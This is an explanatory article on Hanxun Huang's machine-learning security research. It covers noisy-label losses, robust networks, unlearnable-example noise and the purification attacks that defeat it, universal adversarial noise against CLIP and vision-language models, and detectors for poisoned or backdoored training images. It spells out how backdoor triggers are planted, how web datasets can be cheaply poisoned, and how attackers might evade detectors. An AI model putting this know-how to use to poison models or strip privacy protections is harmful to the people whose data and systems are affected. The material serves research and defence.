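# Hanxun Huang's research on unlearnable data, backdoor detection and backdoors in language models

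## Who Hanxun Huang is, and the early work on robust training

Hanxun (Curtis) Huang is a machine learning security researcher at the University of Melbourne. Huang studies how small, deliberate changes to data can stop a model from learning, make it misread an input, or plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular pattern appears. Huang also studies how to find such changes.

Huang took a bachelor's degree at Purdue University, then a master's and a PhD at the University of Melbourne. James Bailey, Xingjun Ma and Sarah Erfani supervised the PhD, according to the profile *Dr Hanxun Huang* at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, an Australian research centre where Huang is a research fellow. All three still frequently co-author papers with Huang. The bibliography dblp lists the thesis, *Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, under 2024. The university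 lists Huang as a postdoctoral research fellow in generative AI in its School of Computing and Information Systems.

Huang's papers include work on photos that models learn nothing from, a method called Cognitive Distillation for finding poisoned images, the X-Transfer attack on image-and-text models, and BackdoorLLM, a prize-winning benchmark of backdoors in language models. Two others, from 2020 and 2021, address the more basic problem of training a model that still works when its labels are wrong or its inputs are designed to fool it.

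### The basic terms, on one photograph

Given a photo of a cat, a classifier that sorts photos into cats, dogs and trucks assigns each label a probability, say 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The loss is a number that measures how bad that answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the photo's label. If the photo is labelled "cat", the loss is 0.36; if it is mislabelled "truck", the loss is 2.30. Training goes through the labelled photos in small batches and, after each batch, changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without checking whether the labels are right.

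In data poisoning, an attacker exploits that gap by changing some of the training data to alter what the model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples changed. Suppose the attacker pastes a small yellow square into 1% of the photos and labels those photos "cat". The model may then learn that a yellow square means cat. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the square.

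The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It is measured with and without the trigger. If the model labels 95 of 100 dog and truck photos as cats when the square is added, and 3 of the same 100 without it, the rates are 95% and 3%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test photos. A competent attack barely changes it, so ordinary testing misses backdoors.

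A defender might look for the poisoned photos with a detector that gives every photo a suspicion score. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned photo gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. Even with a high AUROC, the defender has to choose a cut-off score for flagging photos. If 1% of the photos are poisoned, a cut-off that wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones will flag more clean photos than poisoned ones.

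An attacker can create adversarial noise without access to the training data. The attacker takes a trained model and the cat photo, then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A common limit is 8/255, meaning that no colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 moves by more than 8. To a person the photo looks much the same, but the model's probability for "cat" may fall sharply. Adversarial training, the main defence, repeatedly computes new noise against the current model during training and trains it on the noisy photos with their correct labels. Error-minimizing noise is instead a small change to a training photo that lowers the loss, so that the model learns nothing useful from the photo. A photo with this noise is called an unlearnable example.

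To answer, a model first turns the photo into a list of numbers called a representation. CLIP is a kind of model that trains on pairs of images and captions until matching images and texts have similar representations. It can then classify the cat photo by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog".

### Learning from wrong labels

The earliest paper on Huang's dblp list concerns accidents rather than attacks. Large datasets contain many wrong labels, and a model that trains for long enough with cross-entropy will memorize them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed a change to the loss itself. (Ma and Huang share first authorship as equal contributors.) The change is one division. Compute the loss for the given label, compute what it would have been for every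 possible label, and divide the first by the sum:

normalized loss = L(given label) / [L(label 1) + L(label 2) + … + L(label K)]

For the cat photo, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Label | Probability | Cross-entropy | Normalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.38 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 4.27 | 1.00 |

The last column adds up to 1 whatever the model predicts, and the tolerance to wrong labels follows from that. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. The average loss on the noisy labels is then (1 − η) times the loss on the true label, plus η/(K − 1) times the sum of the losses on the other labels. Since all the losses add up to 1, that second sum is just 1 minus the loss on the true label. Collecting terms gives:

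noisy loss = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean loss + η/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, the noisy loss is a third of the clean loss plus 0.067. The same scaling and shift apply to every model's loss, so the model that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones. This holds as long as the multiplier, here one third, stays positive, which for ten classes means fewer than 90% wrong labels. Plain cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this. Its sum over the three possible labels is 4.27 for the predictions above but 9.23 for a more confident model that predicts probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so random labels penalize confidence even when it is justified.

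Ma and colleagues also proved a version for labels that get confused in particular pairs, such as cats with dogs. This version needs a stronger condition, a model with zero loss on clean data, and they concede that real classes may overlap too much for that. Both proofs assume that, within each true class, labelling errors do not depend on the image. A backdoor attacker breaks this assumption by mislabelling only the photos with the yellow square, so the guarantee does not extend to poisoning.

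The proofs also concern the best possible model, and training may never get there. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes, with 60% wrong labels, normalized cross-entropy stopped the memorizing but ended up less accurate than the ordinary kind. It underfits: the model learns too little. Write P for the cross-entropy on the given label and Q for the sum over the other labels, and the normalized loss is P/(P + Q). Training can lower this fraction by raising Q and leaving P alone. If the model keeps 0.7 on "cat" but moves the rest from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.29 and 0.01, the normalized loss drops from 0.084 to 0.058, and the model is no better at recognizing cats. (The paper puts the largest Q at an even split of the leftover probability. An even split in fact gives the smallest Q, but the argument survives the slip.)

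The remedy pairs two kinds of loss. An active loss, such as cross-entropy, has a term only for the labelled class. A passive loss, such as mean absolute error, also has terms that push down the probability of other classes. Mean absolute error is the total distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer of 1, 0 and 0. For the cat photo that is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Moving probability between "dog" and "truck" leaves it at 0.6, and only a higher probability for "cat" lowers it. An active passive loss is a weighted sum of one noise-tolerant loss of each kind, and it is noise-tolerant too. The pairing itself seems to matter, since two active losses together still underfitted, as did two passive ones, and multiplying a single loss by a constant did little on CIFAR-100.

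On the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, with 60% of the labels wrong at random, cross-entropy reached 40.90% test accuracy and the best earlier method 72.85%. Normalized cross-entropy plus reverse cross-entropy (a passive loss that swaps the roles of prediction and label) reached 79.78%. The combination did not reduce accuracy on clean labels (90.76% against 90.36%). Its advantage was smaller when the errors were more realistic. With 40% of labels wrong according to fixed pairs of classes, it scored 79.59%, against 78.20% for the best earlier method. On a 50-class part of WebVision, whose labels come from web searches, it scored 62.64%, against 61.76% for the best rival and 58.88% for cross-entropy. The weights of the two losses also need tuning for each dataset, and were 1 and 1 on CIFAR-10 but 10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

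*Active Negative Loss* (2024) builds on the active and passive pairing, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) treats the 2020 paper as its closest predecessor. The 2026 paper drops the division between active and passive losses and instead splits any loss into a part whose values add up to a constant and a part that is the same for every class.

### The shape of a robust network

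*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) moves from bad labels to adversarial noise. Researchers commonly believed at the time that adversarial training needs big networks, and that bigger is better. Huang and colleagues tested this on WideResNet-34-10, a network that many defence papers used. It processes an image in three stages, each with five blocks of layers. Depth means the number of blocks in a stage, and width means the number of filters (small pattern detectors) in its layers.

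They tried depths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in each of the three stages, which makes 125 networks, and trained them all on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial method. The noise came from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result to the 8/255 limit. They used 10 steps in training and 20 in testing. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with the noise added.

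A network's size predicted its robustness poorly. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and robust accuracy varied by around 6 percentage points among those with about 20 million. The five most robust networks all had a shallow last stage, with one or three blocks. The best, with 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages, had about half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th.

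Changing the width had much the same effect. Narrowing either of the first two stages hurt, while narrowing the last from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy to about 55% with only 17 million parameters. But removing the last stage altogether put the network 2 points below the standard one. Combining the best depths with the best widths gave no further gain.

Huang and colleagues explain the result using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow on its way to the output. They prove an upper bound on it that rises with width and grows exponentially with depth, so a bigger network may amplify noise more. But a bigger network also has more capacity to fit the noisy training images, so there is a trade-off. This explains only part of the result. The proof assumes random weights, which describe a network better before training than after it, and the bound doesn't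 explain why the last stage should matter most. In the trained networks they measured, narrowing the last stage lowered the amplification of the whole network, but narrowing the first stage did not. They conjecture that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

To check that the rule travels, they doubled all the widths of the slimmed network, to 20, 20 and 8, and compared it with a standard WideResNet of about the same size under several training methods. These are the CIFAR-10 scores under AutoAttack, a battery of attacks that gave the lowest scores of any test in the comparison:

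| Training method | Standard shape | Slim last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| RST, with 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% |

The paper reports a gain of 1 to 3 points across attacks. In the results here, which use the best saved version of each network, the gain is 0.6 to 1.6 points. That is a real improvement from a change that requires nothing extra, but it is small compared with the gap of roughly 9 points between TRADES and the method with extra images.

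Later models have scored much higher. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there gets 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024. The most robust model is a 94-layer WideResNet, far larger than any model in the 2021 study, so the finding that more parameters do not necessarily help looks specific to the training recipes and data of its time.

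Small networks have also become more robust. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the 68-million-parameter network reached with standard adversarial training in 2021.

### Public views

Huang's public record consists almost entirely of technical papers. Huang's website briefly lists interests (trustworthy machine learning, AI safety, cybersecurity) and news of accepted papers, but has nothing on AI policy or catastrophic risk. The closest thing to a general statement is *Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey by Ma, Gao and colleagues on which Huang is the eleventh of 48 authors. Its positions are joint, and none is attributed to Huang individually.

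*Safety at Scale* (2025) surveys 574 technical papers on the safety of large models and of the agents built on them. About 60% of that research is on attacks and 40% on defences. The survey calls for more attention to defences, defences that scale, more comprehensive safety evaluations and international collaboration. Its account of adversarial training matches the experience of 2021. The method is widely regarded as the most effective defence against adversarial noise, but the computation it requires has kept research on it scarce for vision transformers, a newer type of image model.

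## Image noise that blocks learning, and image noise that fools CLIP

Companies have trained commercial models on photos collected from the internet without the consent of the people in them. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed defending against this by adding error-minimizing noise to photos before posting them. The noise is too faint for people to notice.

This is data poisoning by the data's owner. The owner can alter only their own photos, and can't see the rest of the training set, interfere with training, or change the noise after posting the photos. The noise works if a model trained on the noisy photos does badly on ordinary ones.

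### Adversarial noise with the sign reversed

The owner computes the noise against a model of their own, the source model. Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small and common image network. The noise δ and the source model's weights θ come from a single problem:

minimize over θ: the average over all photos of [ minimum over δ of loss(model θ, photo + δ, label) ]

The noise stays within the usual limit of 8/255. The inner minimum finds the noise that makes each photo easiest for the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model on the noisy photos. Adversarial training has the same outer minimum but an inner maximum, because its noise makes each photo as hard as possible.

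The calculation also differs by one sign. Both kinds of noise use the small steps of PGD, and the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss:

adversarial step: photo + α × sign(gradient)

error-minimizing step: photo − α × sign(gradient)

The step size α is a tenth of the limit. For the cat photo in the previous section, the model's probability for "cat" was 0.7 and the loss was 0.36. Adversarial noise might lower the probability to 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while error-minimizing noise might raise it to 0.99, for a loss of 0.01.

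When the loss is near zero, training has almost nothing to correct. With cross-entropy, the push on the model's score for the labelled class equals 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that class, which is 0.3 for the clean cat photo and 0.01 for the noisy one. A scraper's new model starts from random weights, so its loss is high at first, but the loss can fall quickly if the model learns the noise instead of what cats look like. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that networks trained from scratch on effectively protected photos changed their weights very little.

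The method alternates between the two minimums. On CIFAR-10, it trains the source model for 10 updates, then takes 20 noise steps on every photo. It repeats this until the source model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy photos. Each round of training is short, presumably because a well-trained source model would already have a low loss on the clean photos, leaving little for the noise to reduce. The process takes about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

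Noise made this way is sample-wise: each photo has its own pattern. Class-wise noise instead uses one pattern for all cat photos, another for all dog photos, and so on. Computing class-wise noise takes only about 10% of the time of a training run, and Huang and colleagues did it with a fifth of the photos. Because each pattern matches a label, a model can classify the training photos correctly from the pattern alone. Shared patterns are also easier for a scraper to discover than individual ones.

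Random and adversarial noise worked less well. Neither prevented learning when generated separately for each photo. Class-wise versions of both did, but only later in training, so a scraper could get around them by stopping training early.

### What a model still learns

When every CIFAR-10 training image carried error-minimizing noise, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise. Random guessing would give 10%. Noise computed on ResNet-18 also worked against three other networks.

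A real scraper would end up with a mixture of protected and unprotected photos. Huang and colleagues therefore trained one model on the mixture and another on the clean photos alone. These are the results for sample-wise noise:

| Share of photos protected | Trained on all photos | Trained on the clean photos only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
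| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

With 80% of the photos protected, adding them to the clean 20% raised accuracy by 2.55 points. The same photos without noise would have raised it by more than 10, so the noise removed about three quarters of their contribution. But the noise does little to stop a scraper from training a decent classifier, because the clean fifth of the dataset is enough for that, and the model still reaches 86.85% accuracy.

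Some newer noise does make the model worse. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on a mixture of half clean and half protected photos reached 69.68% accuracy, while one trained on the clean half alone reached 91.16%. A scraper would therefore do better to find the protected photos and remove them.

The most realistic test in the 2021 paper used faces. Huang and colleagues protected the photos of 50 people in WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people, using noise computed with a separate set of celebrity photos. They then trained a network to name the person in a photo. On new, clean photos, the network was right 16% of the time for the 50 protected people and 86% of the time for everyone else.

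Face verification, which checks whether two photos show the same person, was harder to stop. It compares representations of the two photos, and the network had learned to make good face representations from the other 10,525 people, so it could still verify the protected 50, though less well than the rest. Verification failed only when the whole dataset carried the noise. AUROC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching pair, was then 53.21%, against 99.75% with clean training data. This is a serious gap in the privacy claim, because a face search tool that compares representations can find a person without having trained on their photos. Adding noise to one person's photos therefore gives little protection against such a tool.

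### Ways around the noise

Huang and colleagues tested some countermeasures themselves. Mixup, which trains on blends of two photos and their labels, raised accuracy on photos with sample-wise noise to 58.51%. With class-wise noise, no data augmentation (random alteration of the training photos) raised accuracy above 22.89%. Adversarial training weakened the protection much more, raising accuracy to about 85%. It still reached 79% when they tripled the noise limit to 24/255, a level at which the noise may be visible.

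Fu, He and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Adversarial training adds noise that pushes the loss back up, so the model again has something to learn. They therefore put a maximum inside the two minimums: the owner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the scraper adds the worst adversarial noise within some limit. With adversarial training at a limit of 4/255, a model reached 89.51% accuracy when trained on clean photos, 88.62% when the photos had the original noise and 48.16% when they had the robust noise. The robust noise also had to account for random transformations of the photo, and accuracy went back up to 89.41% when it didn't.

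The robust noise stops working if the scraper's noise can be as large as the owner's, because the scraper's noise can then cancel the owner's exactly and restore the clean photo. This makes the worst-case loss on a protected photo at least as high as the loss on the clean one, so the owner's noise can't lower it to block learning. The owner therefore needs a larger noise limit than the scraper, but has to keep the noise invisible. The scraper also loses accuracy, since adversarial training at 4/255 lowered accuracy on clean photos by about 5 points.

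Fu and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed protected and clean photos. With 80% of the photos protected and the scraper's limit at 2/255, adding the protected photos to the clean ones did not improve accuracy (82.98%, against 83.37% for the clean photos alone). At 4/255, adding them raised accuracy by almost 9 points, from 79.41% to 88.09%.

A scraper can also clean the photos before training. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step. The model kept each cleaned photo close to the protected one, both in its pixels and in how it looks to a person. The cleaning worked even when the diffusion model had been trained on somewhat different images.

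*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) needs far less data. The scraper has a few unprotected photos of the same type as the protected ones, such as older posts or pictures someone else took at a party, and access to the same protection tool. The scraper runs these photos through the tool, then trains a diffusion model to turn the protected versions back into the originals. The trained model then removes the protection from photos that were not in its training data.

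With 500 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos with error-minimizing noise rose from 23.79% to 93.64%, compared with 94.01% for photos that never had noise. On a set of face photos of 100 people, it rose from 1.72% to 87.80%, compared with 87.84% for photos that never had noise. The robust noise was slightly harder to remove, with accuracy reaching 84.34% with 500 pairs and 93.49% with 2,000. These are the best results from a few settings, so they show the worst case for the photos' owner. Using only 5 or 10 unprotected paintings, the method also removed the marks added by Glaze and Mist, two tools that artists use to protect their style from imitation.

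Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services should check who owns a photo before processing it. That would make pairs harder to get, but would not help with a tool people run on their own computers.

### Noise from a caption

A protection service creates another privacy problem, because many people don't have the hardware to compute the noise and would have to upload the photos they want to keep private. *T2UE* (Ma et al., 2025), with Huang as second author, avoids this by generating the noise from a text description. The user sends the service a caption, gets a noise pattern back and adds it to the photo at home.

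A generator network, adapted from one that draws images from text, produces the noise from CLIP's representation of the caption and some random numbers. To train the generator, the method adds the noise to a photo with that caption, measures how well a fixed CLIP model matches the noisy photo to the caption, and adjusts the generator to improve the match. This is error minimization again, with CLIP's matching loss in place of cross-entropy. The resulting noise carries the caption's meaning, so a new model can match photos to captions from the noise alone.

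Ma and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photos. The caption-based noise cut the share of photos whose correct caption came in the top ten from 49.3% to 18.2%. The 2021 noise, which needs the photos, lowered it to 5.5%, so keeping the photos private meant weaker protection in this test. On CIFAR-10, the caption-based noise was as strong as the best earlier methods, with 10.02% accuracy for class-wise noise and 13.76% for sample-wise noise.

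The robustness tests covered only three kinds of data augmentation and did not include adversarial training or purification. The protection also seems weaker when captions differ between users. With varied captions on the smaller Flickr8k dataset, the top-ten rate was 5.6% with protection and 5.4% without, although the noise still had an effect on two other datasets. The service also still learns whatever the caption reveals.

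### How well the protection holds in 2026

Most of these experiments train a network from scratch. In practice, developers often start from a pretrained model, which can already recognize cats and is therefore less likely to rely on the noise. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 photos and got 61.82% accuracy with the original noise and 74.46% with the robust noise, compared with 84.10% on clean photos. On CIFAR-100, the original noise barely lowered accuracy (55.53%, compared with 55.73% on clean photos). The protection gradually returned as they replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also found that pretraining weakens existing noise, especially when the developer freezes some of the layers.

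Li and colleagues propose a stronger noise in response. They tune it so that a cat photo with the "truck" noise gets the label "truck", even from a pretrained model that has just been trained on correctly labelled photos. This noise cut the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. Others have extended the idea to text, and *TextCloak* (2026) applies it to language models fine-tuned to follow instructions and to reason.

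For photos, the noise is now an obstacle to a careless scraper. It works well against someone who trains from scratch on data that is nearly all protected and doesn't try to clean it. It offers much less protection against someone who starts from a pretrained model, and very little against someone with a few hundred pairs of clean and protected images. The owner also can't update the noise on a photo that others have already copied, so photos protected with the 2021 method now have to withstand the attacks of 2026.

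### One noise pattern that fools many models

At test time, an attacker usually computes adversarial noise for one image and one model. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that causes errors on almost any image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern that would also work on models the attacker has never had access to. They call a pattern "super transferable" if it carries over to new images, datasets, models and tasks.

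Their target was CLIP, whose image encoder turns an image into a representation. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use a CLIP image encoder, so an attacker who fools the encoder may also fool the larger system. They tune the noise to make the noisy image's representation as different as possible from the clean image's. This requires no labels and does not depend on what the encoder is used for.

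The attacker can't use the target model, so the noise has to be made with publicly available encoders as surrogates. Using more surrogates makes the noise transfer better, but running all of them at every step takes a lot of compute. X-Transfer keeps a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and uses only a few at a time. It favours those that the current noise fools least, but occasionally returns to ones it has rarely tried. With the pool of 16, this gave a success rate of 69.2%, against 66.9% when it picked encoders at random. Most of the gain over earlier attacks therefore comes from the varied pool, and the selection method adds a little.

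The attack success rate here has a special meaning, the share of the model's normal performance that the noise destroys. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the rate is 75%. Huang and colleagues tested nine encoders on eight image datasets, with a noise limit of 12/255. The average rates were:

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 51.6% |
| X-Transfer, one surrogate | 48.4% |
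| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6% |

None of the nine encoders was in the pool. For some, the pool included encoders with a similar design and the same training data, which makes transfer easier. But five were OpenAI's original CLIP models, which were trained on data that no encoder in the pool used.

The noise affected vision-language models to varying degrees. With the largest pool, it cut BLIP2's captioning score on one standard dataset by 64.1%, but LLaVA-7B's by only 29.6%. On one set of questions, it lowered MiniGPT-4's score by only 4.0%, less than some earlier attacks did. All of these are small open models, well behind the systems of 2026.

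In a targeted version, the attacker chooses a text and tunes the noise to match it. After noise matching a great white shark flying over a bridge was added to an image of a city at night, LLaVA-7B described the image as "A shark is flying over a city." Huang and colleagues compare such a pattern to a backdoor trigger, since adding it to any image pulls the output towards the attacker's choice. But the pattern exploits a weakness the model has even when nobody has poisoned its training data, so checking the data for tampering would not find it.

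They tested one defence, adversarial training, using two CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned on noise of up to 2/255. It worked well against the standard attack, cutting the average success rate to 13.4% for one encoder and 6.6% for the other. But a different form of the attack, a visible patch with no limit on how much it changes the pixels it covers, had a success rate of about 96% on both encoders.

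## Finding poisoned images in training data

Unlike X-Transfer noise, a planted backdoor comes from poisoned images in the training data, so a defender who finds them can delete them and retrain the model. But they may make up one image in twenty or one in ten thousand, and the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

### The smallest part of an image that matters

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, proposed a method called Cognitive Distillation. It finds the smallest part of an image that is enough to give the same model output. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, then computes a separate mask for each image. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a random colour. The method looks for the mask that minimizes:

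|model(image) − model(masked image)| + α × |m| + β × TV(m)

masked image = m × image + (1 − m) × random colour

The first term is the change in the model's output, which can be its raw score for each class or its representation of the image. Minimizing this term keeps the output nearly the same. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, which penalizes every pixel kept. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth patches over scattered specks. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

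The random colour is different at each of the 100 optimization steps. When Huang and colleagues used black instead, the masks left out the dark pixels of a black-and-white trigger, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

The mask covers the main object in a clean photo, but shrinks to the trigger when the trigger is a small patch. Surprisingly, the mask was also suspiciously small for all eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, such as a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the photo or an Instagram-style filter. It was often just scattered pixels away from the main object.

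To test whether those pixels were enough, Huang and colleagues kept the trigger only where the mask value was above 0.05, restored the clean pixels everywhere else, and trained new models on the result. Triggers that had covered the whole image now covered about 40% of it. The attack success rate hardly fell, and for three attacks it rose slightly. They conjecture that the link between a trigger and a label is much simpler than the link between a cat's appearance and the label "cat", so the model learns only the few clues it needs from the trigger. Because the test images still carried the full trigger, the experiment shows that part of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor, but not that the model ignores the rest.

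The defender flags an image if the L1 norm of its mask is below a threshold. The defender can set this threshold from the mean and spread of the norms, for example at one standard deviation below the mean for some images known to be clean.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 12 attacks, six network architectures and three datasets, with a poisoning rate of 5%. The average AUROC was 96.45% on training images and 94.90% on test images. The best earlier method, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in an image, averaged 84.62% and 82.51%. They ran that method only on CIFAR-10, but the mask method averaged about 95.6% on CIFAR-10 training images, so the difference in datasets doesn't explain the gap. Only three attack tests used datasets other than CIFAR-10. Some results were also much weaker than the averages. For a simple patch trigger, AUROC was 100% on ResNet-18 but only 74.10%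 on a 101-layer ResNet.

A small mask is a sign of a shortcut, which can come from a bias in the dataset as well as from an attack. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. Huang and colleagues picked out the 0.5% of photos with the smallest masks for a gender classifier trained on CelebA. Blond hair and heavy makeup stood out most in that group, which matches a known bias in the dataset.

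### Attackers who know about the mask

An attacker who knows how the detector works can try to make the mask bigger. Huang and colleagues tested this by enlarging the patch and making the Hello Kitty picture more visible. Detection got worse, but to evade it the trigger had to be about as large as the main object in the photo, and a person would notice a trigger that large.

The attacker can also weaken the trigger so that the model relies on it less. The mask method performed better than competing methods when the attacker poisoned fewer images. It did worse when the Hello Kitty picture was faint, with a blending strength below 2%, but the attack was also less effective at that strength.

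A third attacker controls the training as well as the data and pushes the model to spread its attention evenly over poisoned images. AUROC stayed above 80% for the patch triggers. Filter-like triggers produced larger masks, but their attack success rate fell to 40% or less.

Evading detection therefore had a drawback in all three cases, but none of these attackers optimized the trigger itself against the mask calculation. An attacker who did so might get better results.

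### Why CLIP needed another method

Backdooring an ordinary classifier usually requires poisoning 1% to 10% of its training data, but 0.01% can be enough for CLIP. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images. They could still download 2.3 million image-caption pairs, 0.01% of which is about 230. Such datasets are often lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new images at the old addresses. The paper cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web dataset this way costs about $10.

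Many earlier detectors need class labels, but CLIP's training data has only captions. The mask method doesn't need labels, but it solves an optimization problem for every image, which took 11.2 hours on CC3M. The new method took 15 minutes on the same four GPUs. Both methods first require training a CLIP model on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours and isn't included in these times.

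In CLIP, poisoned images tended to have larger masks than clean ones, so Huang and colleagues reversed the rule. The reversed rule worked for most triggers on a ResNet-50 image encoder, but on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, its AUROC for the patch trigger was 8.40%. The original rule would have reached about 92% there, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which rule to use.

### Distances between neighbours

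CLIP's training gives similar images similar representations. The trigger is a strong feature that all the poisoned images share, so their representations form a separate group, far from those of the clean images.

Suppose the defender draws a random batch of 1,024 images, one of which is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. The poisoned image is then the only one of its kind in the batch, and even its nearest neighbours are far away, whereas a clean photo of a dog probably has other animal photos nearby. Huang and colleagues use batches to save computation, but sampling also helps detection, because in the full dataset each poisoned image would have about 229 others like it.

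They compared several ways of scoring this isolation. The simplest is the distance from an image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, written k-dist(q), with k set to 16. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbour o:

SLOF(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of [k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)]

If q's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, and each neighbour's own 16th neighbour is 0.6 away, the score is 1.5. A score well above 1 means q is in a sparser region than its neighbours.

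Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power:

DAO(q) = average over the k nearest neighbours o of [k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)]^LID(o)

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of points grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points along a line (dimension 1) and quadruples it on a plane (dimension 2). In a region of dimension 3, the ratio of 1.5 becomes about 3.4 (1.5³). SLOF is the special case of DAO in which every dimension is 1. DAO has a stronger theoretical basis, but DAO and SLOF gave nearly the same results on ResNet-50.

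These are some of the AUROC scores on CC3M. In the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target, "banana".

| Attack | Masks, ResNet-50 | DAO, ResNet-50 | Masks, ViT-B-16 | DAO, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.17% | 99.86% | 8.40% | 95.27% |
| Clean-label patch | 48.68% | 97.06% | 50.30% | 70.82% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 99.64% | 99.88% | 96.36% | 84.50% |
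| Three triggers, one target | 99.34% | 99.67% | 61.89% | 96.61% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 95.33% | 98.76% | 51.70% | 86.81% |

The weak detection results on ViT-B-16 are less worrying because some of the attacks barely worked there. The clean-label attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time, and the attack with several targets 36.2%. DAO did fail on the blended trigger attack, which succeeded 95.8% of the time, but plain k-dist scored 99.68% on it. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to find the poisoned images and then training any other encoder on the cleaned data.

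DAO on ResNet-50 flags 0.28% of the clean images when it catches 95% of those with the patch trigger. Because poisoning is so rare here, that is about 6,400 clean images for some 220 poisoned ones. For the clean-label attack, it flags 11.45% of the clean images.

### Removing the most suspicious tenth

False alarms matter less if the defender can afford to lose the data. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. These are the attack success rates:

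| Attack | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 75.9% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% |

The last two attacks still worked, but less well. Adding a second training objective, which compares images with each other, cut both success rates to 0.3% or below. Clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed between about 16% and 17%, which is low because the training set was small. Removing 1% of the data was enough for the patch trigger.

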